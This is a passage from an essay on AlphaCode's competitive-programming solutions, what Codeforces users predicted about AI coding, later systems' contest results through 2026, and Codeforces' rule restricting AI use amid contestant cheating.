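But a program can solve the problem without using the insight. A commenter under Una_Shem's post examined a C++ program that AlphaCode had generated for this problem. It computes the AND of every stretch of the list and prints the smallest result. This is always correct, but the program only needed the AND of the whole list, because lengthening a stretch can never raise its AND. The commenter concluded that it "doesn't have a clue" about this simplification. The program also sets up two tables that it never uses.

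The program never carries out a move, so it is not a literal translation of the statement. The model replaced the task with a different one that has the same answer, perhaps because the statement mentions stretches, AND and a minimum, and a program that combines them happens to work. The lists have at most 100 numbers, so the unnecessary computation takes almost no time, and a simpler program would have had no advantage in the filter or the hidden tests.

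### An independent look at the code

*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) compared 44 of AlphaCode's programs with 31,736 human ones. The AlphaCode programs came from DeepMind's demonstration website and included one C++ and one Python solution for each of 22 problems.

To measure similarity, the researchers split each program into overlapping runs of three symbols or words, then divided the number of runs two programs shared by the number in the two combined, so a score of 1 means that all the runs match. On average, AlphaCode's program scored 0.56 against the most similar human program in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four of its programs, all for problems rated 800, matched a human one exactly. Only 3.3% of the runs in its C++ programs, and 8.9% in its Python programs, appeared in no human solution to the same problem. The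 researchers concluded that AlphaCode might not directly clone its training data but generates "a mixture of multiple human codes".

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A run of three symbols can be as short as "i < n", so almost any program would look like a mixture of others, and the study did not measure how similar human solutions are to one another. More importantly, the 22 problems appear to date from after AlphaCode's training data ended, so AlphaCode could not have copied these human solutions. Short programs for very easy problems tend to be similar regardless of who writes them.

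The results on speed are more informative. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues ran each AlphaCode program on the largest inputs the problem allowed and compared it with the most similar human solution. The human program was significantly faster for 11 of the 22 problems in C++ and 6 in Python, while AlphaCode's was only marginally faster for 3 in each language. They counted eight C++ programs and five Python programs that exceeded the five-second limit, although their table of running times shows nine in C++. One C++ program used more than 8,000 MB of memory where a human solution used less than 2 MB.

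The researchers blamed the slowness on unnecessary nested loops in the programs for harder problems. Yet three of the slow C++ programs were for problems rated 800. One of these problems was Cherry, for which the Python program was as fast as human code. Presumably only the Python program used the shortcut of comparing neighbouring numbers. Because the website's weak tests let slow programs through, the sample probably contains more brute force than AlphaCode's accepted contest solutions do. Still, the sample shows that the model often reached a correct answer by trying every possibility instead of using an efficient algorithm.

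### What counts as inventing

A commenter under Una_Shem's post who had once hoped to become a professional Go player saw "more than just implementation" in AlphaCode's programs, because they applied methods such as binary search correctly, but he thought AI could not yet "invent" algorithms. He seems to have meant devising new techniques, and nothing in the evidence suggests that AlphaCode did this. Mirzayanov can hardly have meant the same thing, because competitors don't devise new techniques to solve simple problems either.

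His contrast between inventing an algorithm and implementing it makes more sense if inventing means working out a method that the problem statement does not give. The singers program and the Backspace solution meet this standard, and the failure of recycled solutions shows that the model could not simply have copied such methods from its training data. The programs that ran out of time mostly do not meet it, because the hard part of those problems is finding a fast enough method. Mocha and Math is an intermediate case, because the model found a method that works but missed the fact that makes the problem easy.

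One could also require an inventor to have some idea why the algorithm works. A commenter on Aaronson's post wanted a mathematical justification for the Backspace program, which never reconsiders an earlier choice, before trusting anything like it with a pacemaker. Aaronson replied that he had never formally verified a program he wrote. That is a fair answer about formal proof, but competitors usually have some reason to believe an algorithm will work before they submit it. AlphaCode selected its submissions by checking them against the examples and counting how many other samples agreed with them. By this stricter standard, Davis has the stronger argument, since no step in that process checks whether an algorithm is sound.

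Mirzayanov's implied argument requires only that AlphaCode found some methods that the problem statements did not give away, and it did. It is less clear how often it did so in the ten contests. Most of the problems it solved there were easy, and neither DeepMind nor its critics checked which of the accepted programs needed an idea and which needed only careful reading.

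## What people predicted about automated coding and what happened

Most Codeforces users cared less about how much invention AlphaCode's programs contained than about where such systems were heading. The comments under Una_Shem's post include many predictions, and their scores (votes for minus votes against) give a rough idea of how popular each one was:

| Comment | Score |
|---|---|
| "AI is such a noob" | +871 |
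| AI will not consistently solve much harder problems for about 20 years | +273 |
| Using a publicly available AI in a contest would not break the rules | +272 |
| No strong barrier stops AI from learning to solve harder problems | +148 |
| AI could hit software developers very hard | +111 |
| Much of programming is working out what the customer wants | +2 |
| There will be more cheaters | −47 |

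These votes accumulated over about three years, so some may have been cast after people could see how automated coding was progressing. Jokes also got many upvotes in the thread, and people probably upvoted "noob" to +871 more because it amused them than because they believed it.

### A twenty-year doubt and a warning from Go

The commenter who gave AI about 20 years called AlphaCode amazing and conceded that it might solve the occasional problem that was hard because it required a lot of code. Others wondered which types of problem AI would solve first. One suggested those that a competitor can solve with ready-made code for a data structure. Someone objected that Codeforces probably had fewer than a thousand solutions using one of the rarer structures, too few for a model to learn from. The objection was sensible for AlphaCode, which learned from human solutions, but it would apply to later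 systems only if they learned in the same way.

The commenter who had once hoped to become a professional Go player disagreed, and saw nothing to stop a system like AlphaCode from learning harder algorithms. He recalled that when DeepMind announced its Go program, AlphaGo, no strong player thought it could beat the champion Lee Sedol, which it did in 2016.

Another user pointed out a weakness in the analogy. AlphaGo could produce endless training data by playing against itself, but contest programming had no obvious equivalent. A comment with a score of +114 suggested that researchers might get around this if they had access to the private programs that generate hidden tests. They might then be able to use something like reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for successful attempts. This may be the most perceptive comment in the thread, because OpenAI later relied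 on reinforcement learning to train the models that overtook AlphaCode.

Many users wanted to see AlphaCode's successors compete against Gennady Korotkevich, who uses the handle "tourist" and was for years the site's top competitor. One user thought AI would need about ten years to surpass him, while another wrote that it would not happen "in our century".

### Jobs, customers and a talking dog

The fears about jobs depended on how far AlphaCode's skill would carry over to ordinary work. One user predicted that an AI rated above 2000 would destroy all opportunities for average coders. The headline that Davis criticised, which attributed to DeepMind the claim that its system was as good as an average programmer, must have encouraged these fears.

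The reply about customers was the best argument against them, despite its score of +2. Its writer thought most real programming problems are far less well specified than contest problems. Demand for developers had also grown almost continuously for 50 years while better languages and tools made each developer more productive. But the writer expected systems like AlphaCode to become useful quite quickly for work that is mostly algorithm design.

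A developer made the same point about customers in a comment on Aaronson's blog post, and Aaronson agreed. He said a nine-year-old had asked him whether AlphaCode could write a program to draw her father's bottom, and he invited readers to imagine turning that request into a clear specification.

But his main argument was about how fast AI had progressed. He conceded that AlphaCode relied on brute force, had a modest solve rate, and worked only in an artificial domain. He then told readers to "forget all that" and compare it with the AI of 20 to 25 years earlier, when he was a student, which was the point he made with the talking dog. He predicted only that programming "will look different", and said it wasn't obvious how one got from contest problems to "conquering the human race or whatever".

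In the comments, Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, suggested a different dog analogy. His dog spoke in eloquent paragraphs but was hardly better than existing dogs at reasoning over longer periods. Aaronson raised a related doubt in his update about the exponential growth in samples. He wrote that, on that view, AlphaCode resembles a quantum computer without error correction, which can do something impressive but loses its signal as the computation gets longer. On both views, the next system would have to sustain longer chains of reasoning, and more samples would not be enough.

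Li and colleagues warned in the AlphaCode paper that code generation might eventually lead to systems that write and improve themselves. One writer who summarised the paper for people worried about this risk reacted mildly. He guessed that it had shortened his timeline for advanced AI by a few months to a year, and doubted that doubling AlphaCode's resources would improve its results by even 50%.

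### From AlphaCode 2 to the world finals

Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2 in December 2023. It reported that the system had solved 43% of the problems in twelve past contests and estimated that it did better than 85% of the entrants. Chilli found the accounts that had submitted its programs and reconstructed the results of eleven of the contests. He also got 43%, and calculated an average rating of 1630, which he rounded to about 1650, roughly 400 points above AlphaCode's.

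The improvement was uneven. AlphaCode 2 solved one problem rated 3200, but only four others rated above 1600, and no version of it solved a particular problem rated 1200. Chilli thought this might be because the example tests gave the filter too little information. So Davis's point about AlphaCode's dependence on examples still seemed to apply nearly two years later.

Users questioned AlphaCode 2's solution to the problem rated 3200, which Google had featured in its publicity. The contest was months old and the program closely resembled the published official solution, so they suspected that the official solution had leaked into the training data. A member of the AlphaCode 2 team replied that the researchers had gone to great lengths to prevent this and were confident the system had never seen the problem. He added that it solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on, a far higher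 share than in the test contests.

That is good evidence against widespread leakage, though it cannot rule out a single leaked problem. Even without this problem, AlphaCode 2 would have been well ahead of AlphaCode. Users asked, as they had in 2022, why the company didn't just enter a live contest.

OpenAI announced its o1 models in September 2024. They work through a problem at length before answering, the ability Barak had found missing. The rating people remember, 1807, was better than 93% of competitors. It belonged to a model that OpenAI had trained further for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students. The ordinary o1 was rated 1673. The Decoder attributed the 1807 to o1, but a commenter under a post by sberens explained which rating belonged to which model.

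Neither of those was available to the public, but a smaller model, o1-mini, was, and OpenAI rated it at 1650. Its earlier model, GPT-4o, had scored only 808 in OpenAI's tests, well below AlphaCode. The release of o1-mini mattered more to Codeforces than the record did, because DeepMind had never let contestants use AlphaCode, and now anyone could use a model that was better than most contestants.

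The specialised model still relied on sampling. At the IOI it generated many programs for each problem, submitted 50 and scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. A well-supported comment under sberens's post predicted that this type of AI could not reach grandmaster level, because harder problems need several steps of reasoning and the chance of getting them all right falls exponentially. Davis and Aaronson's colleague had raised the same worry about easier problems in 2022.

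It didn't hold for long. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the system solved 11 of the problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth, and that OpenAI had trained none of the models specifically for the ICPC. The system had the same five hours as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. It may well have generated many candidates internally, but it came close to AlphaCode's limit of ten submissions only on the hardest problem.

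The doubt about the next 20 years was therefore proved wrong in less than four. The former Go player was right that there was no strong barrier, and the argument based on the scarcity of human solutions failed because models learned in another way.

Contests in 2026 were even more one-sided. By then Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had won a contest on the Japanese site AtCoder against 804 human participants, competing in real time and using $1,300 worth of computing. It was an optimisation contest, in which competitors look for the best solutions they can find to problems that are impractical to solve exactly.

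In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat the human finalists in both the optimisation and algorithm contests at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that it solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. The organisers gave OpenAI two awards labelled "humanity surrenders". OpenAI sponsored the event, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes the match as an exhibition. But the humans and the system worked on the same new problems, in the sort of live test that Codeforces users had been requesting since AlphaCode.

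These results do not settle the argument about jobs, because contest problems were still fully specified. A system could win every contest without having to find out what a customer wanted.

### Mirzayanov's rule

On 14 September 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o1, Mirzayanov published a rule restricting AI in Codeforces contests. The timing was probably not a coincidence. The day before, the user di_z (2024) had written in *How to save Codeforces from AI-assisted cheating* that the existence of online contest communities was at stake. Mirzayanov, posting as MikeMirzayanov, didn't mention o1, but he wrote that neural networks were reaching "new heights that cannot be overlooked" and that there was reason to expect further progress.

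The rule covers everyone taking part in a rated round, including those who compete unofficially. They may use AI to translate a problem statement, as long as it doesn't interpret or summarise the text. They may also use code completion for syntax and minor suggestions, and have AI write simple boilerplate such as input and output functions. They may not give an AI system the statement, a summary, an excerpt or a sub-problem to get code or a description of the solution. They also may not ask it why Codeforces rejected a program. Outside contests, they can use AI however they like.

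Most of this follows the distinction Mirzayanov made in 2022 between inventing an algorithm, which he called the most difficult part, and implementing it. Contestants can hand over some of the routine implementation to AI, but they have to find "the core logic or algorithms" themselves. The match isn't perfect, since the ban on asking AI about rejected programs also covers coding mistakes. One commenter also asked how getting a standard algorithm from AI differed from pasting it from a personal template file, as many contestants do.

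The rule also reversed the policy behind a popular comment from 2022. Codeforces then allowed code from any tool published before the round began, so the commenter concluded that a publicly available AI would be legal. The prediction of more cheaters, the least popular in the table, was one of the most accurate, although many of them count as cheaters only because the rules changed.

Mirzayanov opened the 2024 post by saying that not long ago neural networks had "struggled with even the simplest tasks in our competitions". This doesn't necessarily contradict his praise for AlphaCode, which often solved only one easy problem in a contest but could still have exceeded his expectations if he had expected less. He may also have been thinking of the chatbots that his users could try themselves, and GPT-4o's rating of 808 fits his description well. Nobody would guess from the sentence that he had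 once called a neural network a promising new competitor, but he was introducing a ban, and a sharp contrast suited that purpose.

The rule's weakness was enforcement. According to the post, Codeforces would keep identifying cheats as it had "before the AI era", by looking for matching programs. Identical code from two contestants would count as evidence of cheating unless it had been public before the round. A commenter immediately objected that AI can write different programs for the same problem. The reply, apparently from Mirzayanov, was that the site also couldn't tell if a contestant was secretly working with a large team. It couldn't strictly enforce every rule online, and he hoped most participants would keep following them. The reply scored +576 and the rule itself more than +2,500, so users evidently liked the principle, whether or not they thought it would work.

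### Cheating in 2025 and 2026

At first the damage was mostly limited to easier problems. In *How to improve the system for identifying AI cheaters on Codeforces?*, Sunb1m (2025) tested several paid models in March 2025 and found that OpenAI's o3-mini did well on the first three problems of a Division 2 round, which is for competitors below the top levels. From the fourth problem on, its code was often too slow unless he supplied the idea.

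Global Round 29, on 20 September 2025, showed that contestants could now use AI to solve even hard problems. In *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, SirOcylder (2025) complained that accounts that had struggled elsewhere were suddenly solving problem G, and called the round "a prompt-engineering race". One of the round's authors explained that they had tested the problems on several AI tools, but not on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, which could solve G. Codeforces removed many of the suspected cheats and eventually recalculated the ratings.

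Um_nik, a leading competitor who had coordinated the round, thought the worst effect was indirect. More people solved G, worth 4,500 points, than F, worth 3,000, so honest contestants assumed G was easier and skipped F. He advised them to rely less on the number of solvers and more on their own judgement. He also wrote that no Codeforces rule requires authors to make problems that AI can't solve, and he doubted such a rule would appear. He added that AI was forbidden, that online cheating couldn't be completely prevented, and that contestants would have to adapt, which was close to Mirzayanov's position a year earlier.

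Other users wanted much more. vn4k (2026), in *Enough Is Enough*, wrote that detection depended on the community and caught only a few cheats, and proposed an automatic system that would score each submission for suspicion. Such a system would have to avoid punishing honest people, which was already difficult. _Kee describes a public dispute with a contestant who insisted he hadn't cheated after Codeforces disqualified his submissions. Um_nik suspected that the clean-up after Global Round 29 had caught some innocent people. ink65536 reports that Mirzayanov refused even to require identity verification by text message because he valued users' privacy.

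By February 2026, Ruzgar (2026) was reporting in *So many cheaters* that full pages of contestants in an easier round had code that looked AI-written. DNR reported that AI had solved at least seven problems in one Division 1 round, which is for the site's stronger competitors, and that anyone who had quickly given the problems to GPT would have finished in the top four. In 2022, one commenter had predicted that AI would take about ten years to surpass tourist, and another had ruled it out for the century, but cheaters using AI had already placed above him in the two most recent Division 1 rounds.

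DNR didn't blame Mirzayanov or his staff, because he considered AI cheating at scale essentially impossible to prevent. He thought ratings had lost most of their value. One person replied, almost hopefully, that if ratings meant less, people would have less reason to cheat, and the contests might end up with a smaller group who enjoyed them.

Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) was still in force in April 2026 and had barely changed. The first version applied only to rated rounds, and Mirzayanov later added a sentence about unrated ones. He had promised to adapt the rule as AI developed, but the list of what contestants may and may not do stayed the same as models improved from o1-mini, rated 1650, to one that could finish near the top of Division 1.

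### Whether his 2022 statement changed anyone's mind

Within days, news reports had picked up Mirzayanov's statement from DeepMind's announcement. A 2025 review article still repeated his phrase "promising new competitor", but confused AlphaCode's rating with its contest rank. Writers clearly found the phrase useful, and it may also have persuaded people.

There is no direct evidence that Mirzayanov's verdict influenced people's predictions. The commenters who gave reasons for their predictions in 2022 cited AlphaCode's programs, DeepMind's paper or the history of Go and chess. Aaronson was astonished after working through the example problems. The votes aren't evidence of influence either, because nobody asked the voters what they had read.

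People who changed their minds in public tended to cite what later systems could do. Under sberens's post on o1, one user wrote that the results were more impressive than anything he had expected in the next four years. Um_nik began his 2025 post by conceding that someone had correctly predicted that AI would be solving problems at his level within a year. He wrote "you were wrong" about the same person's other prediction, that Um_nik would change his mind about AI once it affected him.
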